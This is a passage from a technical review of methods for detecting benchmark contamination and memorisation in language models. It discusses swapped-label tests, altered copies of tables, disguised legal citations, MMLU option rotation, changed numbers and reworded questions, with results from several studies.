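| positive / negative | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The bottom rows are the control that Halterman and Keith's tests lacked. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the prompt as much as swapping "yes" and "no", but the digits have little meaning in these questions. Random strings such as "xg6a6" behaved much like the digits and letters. Jev can give different answers to the same prompt, but at most 1.3% of its decisions changed in repeated runs, so chance explains very little of the 32.5%.

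Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered Jev's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two categories) from 71.3% to 51.6%, about the level of guessing. Laya's fell from 87.2% to 28.4%.

Sun and colleagues also separated the effect of the words' meaning from the effect of Laya's training on them. That training used answers named yes/no and false/true, but never absent/present, positive/negative or rejected/accepted. Swapping the pairs not used in training changed 47% of Laya's decisions, 41 points more than swapping neutral names. The effect was another 16 points larger for the pairs used in training. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the words mean, and part of the 16 points may too, since "yes" and "no" are especially clear opposites.

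The labels "positive" and "negative" had only a small effect on Jev in questions about invoices, where "positive" is just a loose way of saying that the invoice matches. This doesn't show that Jev would classify film reviews accurately with the labels swapped, because "positive" is the literal name of the sentiment in a favourable review.

Azizi and colleagues ran that harder test on open models, using SST-2 and two inference tasks, RTE and the three-label CB. The table gives combined accuracy on the three tasks.

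| Model | Usual names and definitions | Names only | Letters and definitions | Letters only | Swapped names and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 84.9% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 56.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.5% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 54.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 73.6% | 66.2% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| VON | 85.1% | 51.0% | 85.1% | 51.0% | 85.1% |

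Laya can use the definitions, since it scores 79.7% with letters and definitions but only 56.9% with letters alone. When it also has the names, deleting the definitions does not lower its score. By the formula for swapped scores, answers from Laya and Qwen2.5-1.5B matched the stated definitions on practically none of the items, and those from Mistral-7B on a little over half. These estimates are rough because CB has a third label.

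VON, another open decision model, seems immune to swapped names because its program sends the model only the definitions and uses the names afterwards to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues kept the same weights but changed one expression in the code so that each name appeared in front of its definition, as it does in Laya. VON's swapped score fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. When they removed the names from Laya's input, Laya scored 80.7% whatever the options were called.

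If Jev also relies on label names, a description in the prompt may correct a misleading label less than the prompt's writer expects. Deußer and colleagues' AG News prompts, for instance, kept the word "World" beside its description. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) suggests that this reliance may contribute to Jev's errors on labels whose names leave out part of what the annotators meant.

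### Why a drop need not mean memory

The main objection to altered-label tests is that a model can score lower after a swap without having memorised anything. The clearest evidence for this is from PolicyBench, a set of customer-support tickets that Azizi and colleagues generated by program. One option's definition states a rule, for instance that the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund. The right answer follows from how the program built the ticket, so there is no earlier copy of the labels that a model could have memorised.

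A second version of Laya scored 79.1% on PolicyBench when the options had fitting names, "escalate" and "hold". With the names swapped, it scored 53.0%, close to guessing. On SST-2, readers could easily mistake the same 26-point drop for a sign of memorised labels.

The main version of Laya did the opposite, scoring 74.2% with fitting names, 83.6% with swapped ones and 89.3% with letters. On the public tasks, swapping had cut its score from 84.9% to 13.6%. This contrast could arise without memorisation, even though the model collapsed only on datasets it might have seen. Relying on the label names works on SST-2, where a model can answer from them alone, but not on PolicyBench, where "escalate" and "hold" reveal almost nothing about which customers have to be on the Enterprise plan.

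The wording of the definitions can also affect whether swapping the label names lowers a model's score. In their first version of PolicyBench, Azizi and colleagues defined the second option as "none of the above applies", and swapping the names lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 75.1% to 50.1%. After they replaced that phrase with an explicit statement of the opposite rule, swapping raised the score from 78.9% to 83.5%. Models tended to favour the option with the more specific definition, so the first version's results combined this preference with the effect of the names.

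Weak instruction-following can produce scores below chance. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which reverses the right answer. VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3% because it gave nearly the same answers as before. Although the questions came from public datasets, VON had failed to process the negation, and a swapped-label test requires a model to handle a similar reversal.

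Two hypothetical models illustrate how little the scores may reveal. The first reads reviews with 90% accuracy and has memorised the label words for a random 30% of them, which it repeats whenever they are among the options. The second has memorised nothing and reads reviews with 93% accuracy, but when the label names conflict with the rule, it follows the names on 35% of the items.

| Labels | 30% memorised | Nothing memorised |
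|---|---|---|
| Usual names | 93% | 93% |
| Codes | 90% | 93%, less the cost of codes |
| Swapped names | 63% | 63% |

Scores are the same with the usual labels and with swapped labels. Using codes as labels should produce a three-point gap between the models, but Cook and Song found that codes lower scores by about that much anyway.

To measure how much of a drop comes from memory, researchers need to compare two sets of reviews on which the label names influence the model equally. They can run the same swap on newly written reviews, as some work on tables has done. A developer who has planted test items in the training data could also compare the drop on planted and unplanted reviews.

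### What a stable score rules out

If a model's score stays about the same when the labels are renamed, it doesn't depend on the exact label words, whether through memory or through their ordinary meaning. This is especially useful to anyone who wants to apply the model to categories with odd names or unusual definitions. Swapping the labels is the hardest test, because a model can't pass it by using the names as hints.

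However, researchers who rename labels must also remove the old names from the definitions. Sun and colleagues left 600 questions out of their main results because the definitions began with "yes" or "no". If a code's definition reads "the review is positive", a model can still use the ordinary meaning of "positive", so a stable score shows only that it can convert a word into a letter.

Even a clean renaming test can't rule out that a model has memorised the correct answers. A model that has memorised which reviews are negative, and follows instructions well, will score the same with any set of label names. Better instruction-following makes this easier, so a stable score may be weaker evidence against memorisation in a strong model than in a weak one. VON is an extreme case because the model never sees its label names. It would pass every renaming test even if the model had memorised the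 sentiment of every sentence in SST-2.

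## Tables written as text: altered copies and new datasets compared

An altered-label test needs a control in which researchers make the same alteration to data the model has not seen. Some of the best comparisons of this kind use tables. A researcher writes out each row as a line of text, and the model names the class. For an invented row from a census table, the prompt might be:

> Age = 41, Education = Bachelor's, Occupation = Sales, Hours per week = 50. Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Answer yes or no.

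Classifying table rows written as text is text classification with very uniform texts, and several of the best-known tables are older than AG News. Tables are also easier to alter than prose. Changing a petal's length from 5.1 to 5.2 centimetres rarely changes which species is the correct label, but it makes the row harder to match to a memorised copy.

### Reciting the rows

Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten tables. They distinguish between knowledge of a dataset (such as its column names), learning from it (how the columns relate to each other) and memorisation of its rows. Four of their tests were:

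- Feature names: given the dataset's name and first column name, list the other columns.
- Header: given the first few rows of the file, continue it.
- Row completion: given several consecutive rows from a random place in the file, write the next one exactly.
- Feature completion: given a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a long decimal, supply that value.

Success on the last two tests is usually better evidence of memorisation than completing a news story, because a model can't work out a passenger's name from her age and fare. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) continued the work in a second paper with the same main title, and the table shows some of that paper's results for GPT-4.

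| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows completed | Nearly unique values completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Whether a passenger survived | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | Species of flower | 125 of 136 | not tested |
| Wine | Type of wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | Whether a patient has diabetes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
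| ACS Income (2022 data) | Income | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-4 could recite the first rows of the Adult dataset but none of the rows chosen at random. The first paper suggests that this is because programmers often print the first few rows of a dataset in notebooks they publish online.

A model may have seen a table even if it fails these tests. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the same kind of tests on six open models, none of which completed a single row of Adult. They then used multiple-choice questions, such as which of five sets of values belongs in a row's missing cells, and found evidence of contamination in four of eight public tables. But they count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing. A model that knows husbands are usually men could pass that test on Adult without having seen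 the table. Silvestri and colleagues accept that beating random guessing is weaker evidence than beating guesses based on the table's own statistics.

### Four versions of each table

The accuracy figures in both *Elephants Never Forget* papers are few-shot, because each prompt included 20 labelled rows.

In the first paper, GPT-4 got 98% on Titanic, while a conventional classifier trained on the whole training set got 84%. Bordt and colleagues attribute GPT-4's score to memorisation. On a table of pneumonia patients that had never been on the internet, GPT-4 got 81% and the same kind of classifier got 90%. As is usual with recency checks, this comparison is weakened because the two tables differ in more than whether they were available online.

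For the second paper, Bordt and colleagues made four versions of each table:

- Original: the values and column names are as in the public file, and the prompt names the dataset.
- Perturbed: the numbers differ by about 1%, and new values replace names and other identifiers. The prompt still names the dataset.
- Task: the perturbed numbers are rounded, the columns and categories have new wording ("BMI" becomes "Body Mass Index"), and the prompt describes the task without naming the dataset.
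- Statistical: the columns are X1, X2 and so on, every category is a number, and all numbers are on a common scale.

The table gives average accuracy on the five famous datasets at the top of the previous table and on four novel ones: ACS Income, ACS Travel, a small table of hospital patients, and FICO, a credit dataset available only after registration. The averages leave out Spaceship Titanic, a synthetic dataset about a fictional event.

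| Model | Datasets | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Famous | 89.2% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 | Novel | 69.0% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Famous | 83.8% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Novel | 64.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Famous | 83.2% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Novel | 69.5% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 56.5% |

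GPT-4 lost 4.0 points on the famous datasets when the values changed and another 2.4 when the wording changed too. Neither change had a significant effect on the novel datasets. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation had inflated the scores on the famous datasets.

Titanic accounts for half of GPT-4's 6.4-point loss. Its accuracy there fell from 96% to 82% when the names and numbers changed, then to 80%. On Diabetes it lost only one point, although it could supply 97% of the nearly unique values. It got 74% of the diagnoses right, compared with 78% for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. So GPT-4 could recite much of the Diabetes table but made little use of that memory when it classified patients. Magar and Schwartz found a similar gap between remembering planted labels and using them.

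The two ACS tables may not be entirely "novel". They come from a 2022 survey, and the version of GPT-4 in this experiment had training data up to December 2023, so it could have seen some of the survey's data. The main evidence that the tables were new to it is that it failed the recall tests.

The second paper also compares GPT-4's performance on the same task before and after its training cutoff. The model had to predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ stock index from the previous 20 days. Its average error was 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022, which was after the training cutoff of the version tested. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022. The task is forecasting rather than classification, but it shows how large the effect of memory can be when the answer is a number the model has seen.

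### TabLens: zero-shot scores on old and new tables

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) introduced TabLens, a benchmark that tests models on tables with and without examples. They scored five models zero-shot on 24 classic datasets and on eight published after October 2024. The eight newer datasets were published after the training cutoffs of four of the models, but possibly not after that of the fifth, GLM-4.7-Flash.

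The scores are ROC-AUC, not accuracy. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | 24 classic datasets | 8 new datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.657 | 0.032 |
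| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.608 | 0.587 | 0.021 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.060 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, with 16 examples | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 |

All five language models did better on the classic datasets than on the new ones. The last row, for TabPFN-3 Plus, helps check whether the datasets differ in difficulty. This model belongs to a family that learned to classify from synthetic tables, so it shouldn't benefit from having memorised famous ones, yet it also did better on the classic datasets. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are probably just harder.

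Subtracting TabPFN's difference removes most of the language models' advantage on the classic datasets, leaving 0.024 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.017 for GLM and nothing for the Qwen models. Elsewhere, the study gives TabPFN's average on the classic datasets as 0.772, which would make its drop about 0.08, larger than that of any language model. With either figure, there is no consistent sign of memorisation.

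The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the eight new datasets range from 0.52 to 0.995, so the standard error of its advantage on the classic datasets is about 0.06, nearly as large as the advantage itself. The highest score is for telling giant stars from dwarf stars, which a model can do from textbook astronomy. GPT-4o-mini's average on the other seven new datasets is 0.617. Grushina and colleagues also replaced every score below 0.5 with one minus that score, which raises the weakest results. If scores below 0.5 are more common on the new datasets, the replacement narrows the gap between classic and new.

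They also tested for memorisation directly by checking whether three of the models recognised the classic datasets and could fill in missing cells. Only two datasets looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini filled in 53% of the cells correctly on Adult, compared with 38.5% for random draws from each column, and Qwen3-14B got 47% on a telephone company's customer data, compared with 41.4%. But Qwen got 1% on a breast cancer dataset where random draws would get 38.2%. Guessing common values should have brought it much closer to that baseline, so it may have failed to answer in the expected form. The other negative results are therefore also weak evidence that the models hadn't memorised the data.

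In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025) tested models zero-shot without letting them recall the answer for a particular row. They gave each model only the column names and asked it to write a short set of rules, which a program then applied to the data. The four models' median F1 scores were between 0.49 and 0.62 on the ten public datasets that at least one model seemed to know or to have partly memorised, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on two private medical datasets. Two private datasets are too few for a firm comparison, but familiarity with a table gave no obvious advantage when the model had to state a general rule.

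### Combining the two comparisons

TabLens also tests altered copies of the classic datasets. When Grushina and colleagues replaced the column names with placeholders but kept the task description, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.728 to 0.641. Some of that drop could come from the model recalling less memorised data, but column names also carry meaning, so removing them would also hurt the performance of a model that had never seen the data. To separate these effects, they would have needed to run the same test on the new datasets.

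The combined design uses four scores, for an old dataset, a new one and an altered copy of each:

excess drop = (old original − old altered) − (new original − new altered)

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model gets these scores:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dataset | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| New dataset | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

Alteration lowered the score by 7 points on data the model can't have memorised, so it should account for 7 of the 12 points lost on the old dataset. That leaves 5 points unexplained by the general effect of alteration. The old dataset can be easier than the new one without affecting this result, because each drop compares scores within one dataset. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

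To see what the 5 points can stand for, let m be the points that memory adds on the old original, and m′ the points it still adds on the altered copy. Let c_old and c_new be what the alteration would cost a model with no memory of either dataset. Then

excess drop = (m − m′) + (c_old − c_new)

The excess drop equals the effect of memory only if the alteration blocks all memory (m′ = 0) and makes the task harder by the same amount on both datasets (c_old = c_new).

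The averages from *Elephants Never Forget* show how much depends on the second condition. The table gives the excess drop from the original version to each of the last two.

| Model | Original to task version | Original to statistical version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.7 points | 0.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 points | −5.2 points |

In the second column, GPT-4's excess almost vanishes and Llama's is negative. If both columns measured memory, they should be similar, or the second should be larger, because the statistical version is harder to recognise. The alteration probably increased the task's difficulty much more for the novel datasets. Flower and wine types differ so clearly in their measurements that GPT-4 still got 92% and 90% right from unlabelled numbers and 20 examples, while its accuracy on the novel ACS Travel dataset fell from 62% to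 48%.

Bordt and colleagues checked whether their alterations made the tables harder, and logistic regression scored almost the same on every version of the famous tables. But logistic regression uses only the numbers, not the meaning of column names such as "Body Mass Index". The check therefore shows that the statistical pattern in the data survived, but not how much worse a language model does without the column names.

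The task version keeps the meaning of the columns, so GPT-4's excess of 7.7 points there is better evidence of memorisation. The uncertainty is about two points, based on the standard errors of the individual scores and not counting the choice of datasets. Leaving out Titanic reduces the excess to about 5 points. Llama's excess of 1.5 points is too small to mean much. The open models in the study also seemed to have memorised fewer entire tables.

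### What can distort the excess drop

An alteration that looks equally hard for both datasets can still lower the score more on the one where the model started higher. If both datasets in the invented example have two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%. On the new dataset, the model starts 30 points above guessing and loses 7 of those points, or 23%. Losing the same share of the old dataset's 40 points would be a drop of 9.3 points, which leaves an excess of only 2.7 points instead of 5. Researchers therefore need to decide before seeing the results whether to compare losses in points or as shares of the score above guessing, or find old and new datasets on which the model scores about the same. GPT-4 started about 20 points higher on the famous tables than on the novel ones, so this problem could affect its result too.

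The excess drop can also be too small. A model may still recognise a famous table after the numbers change by 1%, especially if the prompt names it. It may also have learned general patterns from the dataset, which it can still use when each number changes slightly. For example, GPT-3.5 could generate new rows for a table of Californian house prices that matched the correlations in the real data, although only 0.1% of the generated rows were copies. Whether such learning should count as contamination depends on the purpose of the test, since the patterns may help with other house prices in California but not with those in another country.

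If the new dataset was also in the training data, altering it removes some memory of it too, so the subtraction hides part of the effect. Release dates are an unreliable guide, as HWU64 and MASSIVE showed, so it is better to search the training data where it is public. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained on about 4 million tables. The model scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment whose test rows were in the training data. They also searched for indirect leaks, such as tables that match dates with days of the week, which can reveal an answer even when the test row itself is absent.

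Combining four scores combines their random errors. With 1,000 test items per dataset, the 5-point excess in the invented example would have a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The margin is smaller if the model usually gets the same items right in both versions, because the original and the altered copy then share much of their error. More items would reduce this uncertainty, but more datasets are needed to test whether the result holds beyond this pair.

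The design would be harder to apply to AG News than to tables. Researchers would need recent stories sorted by the same rules as the old ones, and those rules were never published. They would also need a way to disguise both sets without changing the stories' topics. Replacing company and personal names might work, but a company's name is sometimes the best clue to whether a story belongs under Business or Sci/Tech.

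## Legal holdings and exam questions: altering the question

Court opinions are easier to disguise than news stories. Many of the names in them belong to parties in earlier cases and have little bearing on the point of law, so a researcher can replace them without changing the right answer. Arvin (2025) did this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, using CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset made from American court opinions. The answer options stay the same, unlike in tests that rename the labels.

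### Invented citations

When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short summary in brackets of its holding, the rule that the court established or applied. CaseHOLD replaces this summary with a blank, and the model has to pick the missing text from five options. The published opinion still contains that text, so a model trained on court opinions may have read the question together with its answer, even if CaseHOLD itself was never in its training data.

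Arvin tested eight models on all 5,314 test questions and asked them to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.744. Arvin then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage with invented case names and citations. "Harmon v. OKI Sys., 115 F.3d 477", for example, became "Taylor v. XYZ Corp., 123 P.2d 789". The median passage needed 91 single-character edits, which changed about 10% of it.

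GPT-4o changed its answer to 12% of the questions, and its macro-F1 fell by 1.6 points to 0.728. If its accuracy fell by the same amount, at most 6.8% of the questions went from right to wrong, and at most 5.2% went from wrong to right. Arvin doesn't report how many answers change after an edit of similar size that leaves the citations alone, so the changes may have little to do with the citations.

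Some of the drop could also come from mistakes in the rewriting. "P.2d" refers to a series that publishes decisions of state courts in the western United States, but the rewritten citation still assigns the Taylor case to a federal appeals court. This mismatch might lead a model that has learned how citations work to answer incorrectly.

The result is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't depend on case names to find the holding. It is weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because about 90% of each passage stays the same. The rewritten Harmon passage still has the real statute section numbers and a quotation of about 30 words from a real ruling, and the correct option is unchanged. A model that had memorised the opinion could recognise it from the quotation and recall how the sentence ended. Arvin accepts that the test isn't conclusive. A better test would make the same edits to opinions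 published after the training cutoff and compare the two drops in score, as researchers have done with tables.

### Jev's exam results

Deußer and colleagues found a more suspicious score when they tested Jev on MMLU, a 2020 collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Jev picks an option in a single pass, without working anything out in writing, and its maker lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. They therefore expected subjects that need a lot of calculation, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, to be among its worst. The table compares Jev's accuracy on these subjects with its accuracy on the rest, for MMLU and C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese.

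| Questions | Number | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, calculation-heavy | 2,207 | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 11,835 | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| C-Eval, calculation-heavy | 3,389 | 81.4% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| C-Eval, other subjects | 8,953 | 84.9% | 81.2% | 56.6% |

Jev on MMLU is the only case where a model does better on the calculation-heavy subjects than on the others. It got 94.8% on MMLU's high-school mathematics but 59.6% on C-Eval's. Jev works best in English, but a weakness in Chinese should lower its scores on both groups of subjects. Both open models did worse on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects than on its other subjects, so the calculations aren't simply easy.

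On C-Eval's calculation-heavy subjects, Jev leads Qwen by 7.0 points. On the other subjects, its lead is 4.6 points larger on MMLU than on C-Eval, perhaps because MMLU is in English. Adding both figures to Qwen's 74.7% on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects gives a rough expected score of about 86% for Jev. Its actual score is 8 points higher, and that gap needs explaining. The estimate assumes that the switch to English helps Jev equally in both groups of subjects.

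### Rotated options and missing questions

Jev could have memorised the exam answers in several forms. Take an invented question:

> A tank holds 240 litres and loses 8 litres a minute. How many minutes does it take to empty?
> A) 24, B) 28, C) 30, D) 32

The answer is C. A researcher can move the options to different letters, remove the question, reword it, or change a number. If the tank holds 256 litres, for instance, the answer becomes 32, but the old answer is still one of the options. The table shows how four simplified models would respond.

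| What the model has memorised | Options rotated | Question withheld | Question reworded | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter C for this question | wrong | a guess | right, if it recognises the question | wrong |
| That 30 is correct among these four options | right | right | right | wrong |
| This question with the answer 30 | right | a guess | right, if it recognises the question | wrong |
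| Nothing, but it can do the division | right | a guess | right | right |

Deußer and colleagues tried the first two alterations on the 2,207 calculation-heavy questions. When they rotated the options so that each had a new letter, Jev again scored 94.3%. If it had memorised the answer letters, it would have kept choosing letters that were now wrong. The open models' scores changed by at most half a point.

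Option order does matter for some models. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models score highest on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, when the options are in their original order. It attributes this to a preference for certain positions. So even if Jev's score had dropped, that wouldn't have proved it had memorised the letters.

When Deußer and colleagues showed Jev only the subject and the four options, without the question, its accuracy fell to 31.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If Jev had memorised the correct option for a share m of the option sets and guessed on the rest, its score would be m + 0.25 × (1 − m). A score of 31.5% makes m about 9%, which is far too little to explain its accuracy when the question is included.

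Even those 9% may not have been memorised, because the options often contain clues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the questions, and GPT-5 still got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. In the written reasoning the researchers read, models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to guess the missing question. Some used cruder tricks, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen.

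Wrong options written by people or programs can contain further clues to the answer. A language model wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to answer the benchmark's questions from the options alone and got 41% right, where guessing gives 10%.

C-Eval gives a rough idea of how much such clues help Jev. Without the questions, Jev scored 37.3% on C-Eval's calculation-heavy subjects, where its ordinary results are not suspicious. If memorised option sets explained its MMLU score, it should have scored higher without the questions on MMLU than on C-Eval, but it scored lower. Qwen scored 35.1% on MMLU without the questions, slightly higher than Jev.

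### Why memorised pairs remain possible

Neither alteration can detect a model that has memorised questions together with the text of their answers. Rotating the options leaves the question and the text of the correct answer unchanged, so the model can still find it. Withholding the question removes what the model needs to recall the answer, so its score falls towards chance, as it would if the model had to calculate the answer. Jev's results fit both of the last two rows of the table.

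Deußer and colleagues still consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation, mainly because these questions were hard for the open models, which also answered in a single pass. They say that nobody can confirm this without access to Jev's training data.

MMLU is widely available. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, counts 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated in one web corpus used for training. But Qwen and Gemma were probably also trained on web pages with MMLU questions, and they show no such pattern. If exposure explains Jev's score, Jev was probably exposed more often, later in training or in a form closer to the test.

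Jev might instead be unusually good at this kind of question after training on many similar ones. Models can do some mathematics without written steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the models solved around 20% of grade-school problems at the first attempt in English and several other major languages, and very few competition problems. Jev's task is easier because it only has to choose among four options, but 99.0% on college physics is still surprising.

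### Changing the numbers

Deußer and colleagues suggest changing the numbers in the calculation problems. They call this the decisive test but left it to future work. If Jev can do the calculations, it should still score about 94%. If it has memorised the pairs, its score should fall, perhaps to around the 86% estimated above. With over 2,000 questions, chance would be very unlikely to cause a drop that large. Some questions, such as those in formal logic, have no numbers to change, so the actual test would have fewer questions.

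The wrong answers would also be informative if the old answer stayed among the options. A model that picks at random among the three wrong options would choose the old answer a third of the time. If Jev chose it much more often, that would suggest memorisation, although the old answer could also be a plausible mistake. The test would cost very little to run, since Deußer and colleagues paid less than $10 for the 346,009 requests in their main evaluation of Jev. Most of the work would be writing the new questions and checking their answers.

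Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their three open models. For each model, they took the grade-school problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning, changed one number in each problem, and gave the model ten more attempts. In English, the models gave the old answer again for 27% to 32% of the problems, depending on the model. When the models could reason in writing, this fell to between 16% and 25%.

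Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of partial memorisation and treat the figures as an upper bound, since the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems. Ten attempts also give a model ten chances to reach the old answer through an arithmetic mistake. The measure doesn't show how often the models found the new answer, so a model that rarely repeats the old one may still be bad at the calculation.

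The new numbers also have to be as easy to work with as the old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), the best-known test of this type, turned 100 grade-school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It reported lower scores across 25 models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models, all open and with under 30 billion parameters. After accounting for the fact that versions of the same problem are not independent, it found a significant change in only eight models.

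Długosz and colleagues also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals. When they adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers would be a serious problem in a test of Jev, whose maker warns about its arithmetic, so the new numbers in an MMLU test should have about as many digits as the old ones.

### Changing every name and number

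In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten versions of each article, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the new values consistent, so that, for instance, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to total casualties. The model always had the article in its prompt.

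Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones. All nine models did significantly worse on the invented articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, when questions required reasoning and their answers changed with the article. Only three did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, so the invented articles don't seem to be much harder to read, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

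When a model got one of the changed reasoning questions wrong, it gave the answer from the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiarity with the facts seems to help models reason about a text, but they rarely repeat the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues could not identify how familiarity helps.

These results also complicate the test proposed for Jev. The questions were new, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised them with their answers, yet they still lost about 7 points. Their training had already covered the subject. A similar drop on an MMLU question about a real company or a historical event, after a change of names and dates, would therefore not be evidence of contamination. The problem should be smaller for a question about draining a tank, because the training data has no facts about an invented tank.

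### Rewording the question

Researchers can reword a question without working out a new answer, so they can test whole benchmarks this way. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five new wordings of each question in six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, most of them open models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the new wordings, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Across the original and the five new wordings, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

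Rewording the questions hardly changed the models' ranking, with a correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. If memorised wording had helped some models much more than others, their order should have changed. Either memorised wording helped most models about equally, or the new wordings were slightly harder for all of them. GPT-4o mini may have made some questions less clear when it reworded them, and Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the new wordings by hand. More models tended to lose points on older benchmarks, as one would expect from contamination, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not significant.

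A smaller study shows that results can depend heavily on which model rewords the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after rewording. But GPT-4o, which wrote the reworded versions, gained 9 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, which is close to guessing and suggests that the scoring program failed to parse many of its answers. With only 100 questions, each model's score also has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way.

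Rewording the questions would be a weaker test of Jev than changing the numbers. If Jev has memorised that the tank takes 30 minutes to empty, it may recognise the reworded problem and still give the right answer, so a stable score would not rule out memorisation.

Text classification has no simple equivalent of changing a number. Arithmetic determines the new answer to the tank question, but a researcher who edited an AG News story would have to guess its new label.

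## Labels that say less than the annotators meant: 20 Newsgroups and 46 recent test sets

The gold label can be hard to guess even when a text is unedited. In 20 Newsgroups, the words of a message can fit several groups where its author could have posted it.

### Posts that fit several groups

These three posts are invented:

| Post | Groups it could have come from |
|---|---|
| "My screen locks up whenever I switch to 256 colours. Is there a newer driver for this card?" | comp.os.ms-windows.misc, comp.sys.ibm.pc.hardware, comp.graphics |
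| "You still haven't answered me. What evidence would change your mind about God?" | alt.atheism, soc.religion.christian, talk.religion.misc |
| "Thanks to everyone who replied. I'll post a summary next week." | any of the 20 |

Whoever wrote the first post probably chose the group whose readers seemed most likely to help. A better model can't recover that choice, because the text doesn't contain it. If one post in ten fitted three groups equally well, and every other post fitted only one, a perfect reader would score about 93% on average.

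A real post that Cook and Song print with their prompts is a fairer test than the note of thanks because it contains a clue to its newsgroup. The writer asks about the different models of the "88-89 bonnevilles" and the best time of year to buy one. The text never mentions a car, and Triumph made a motorcycle called the Bonneville. But the writer also lists versions such as the SSE, a Pontiac car, so the post belongs in rec.autos. A model that chose rec.motorcycles would have missed that clue.

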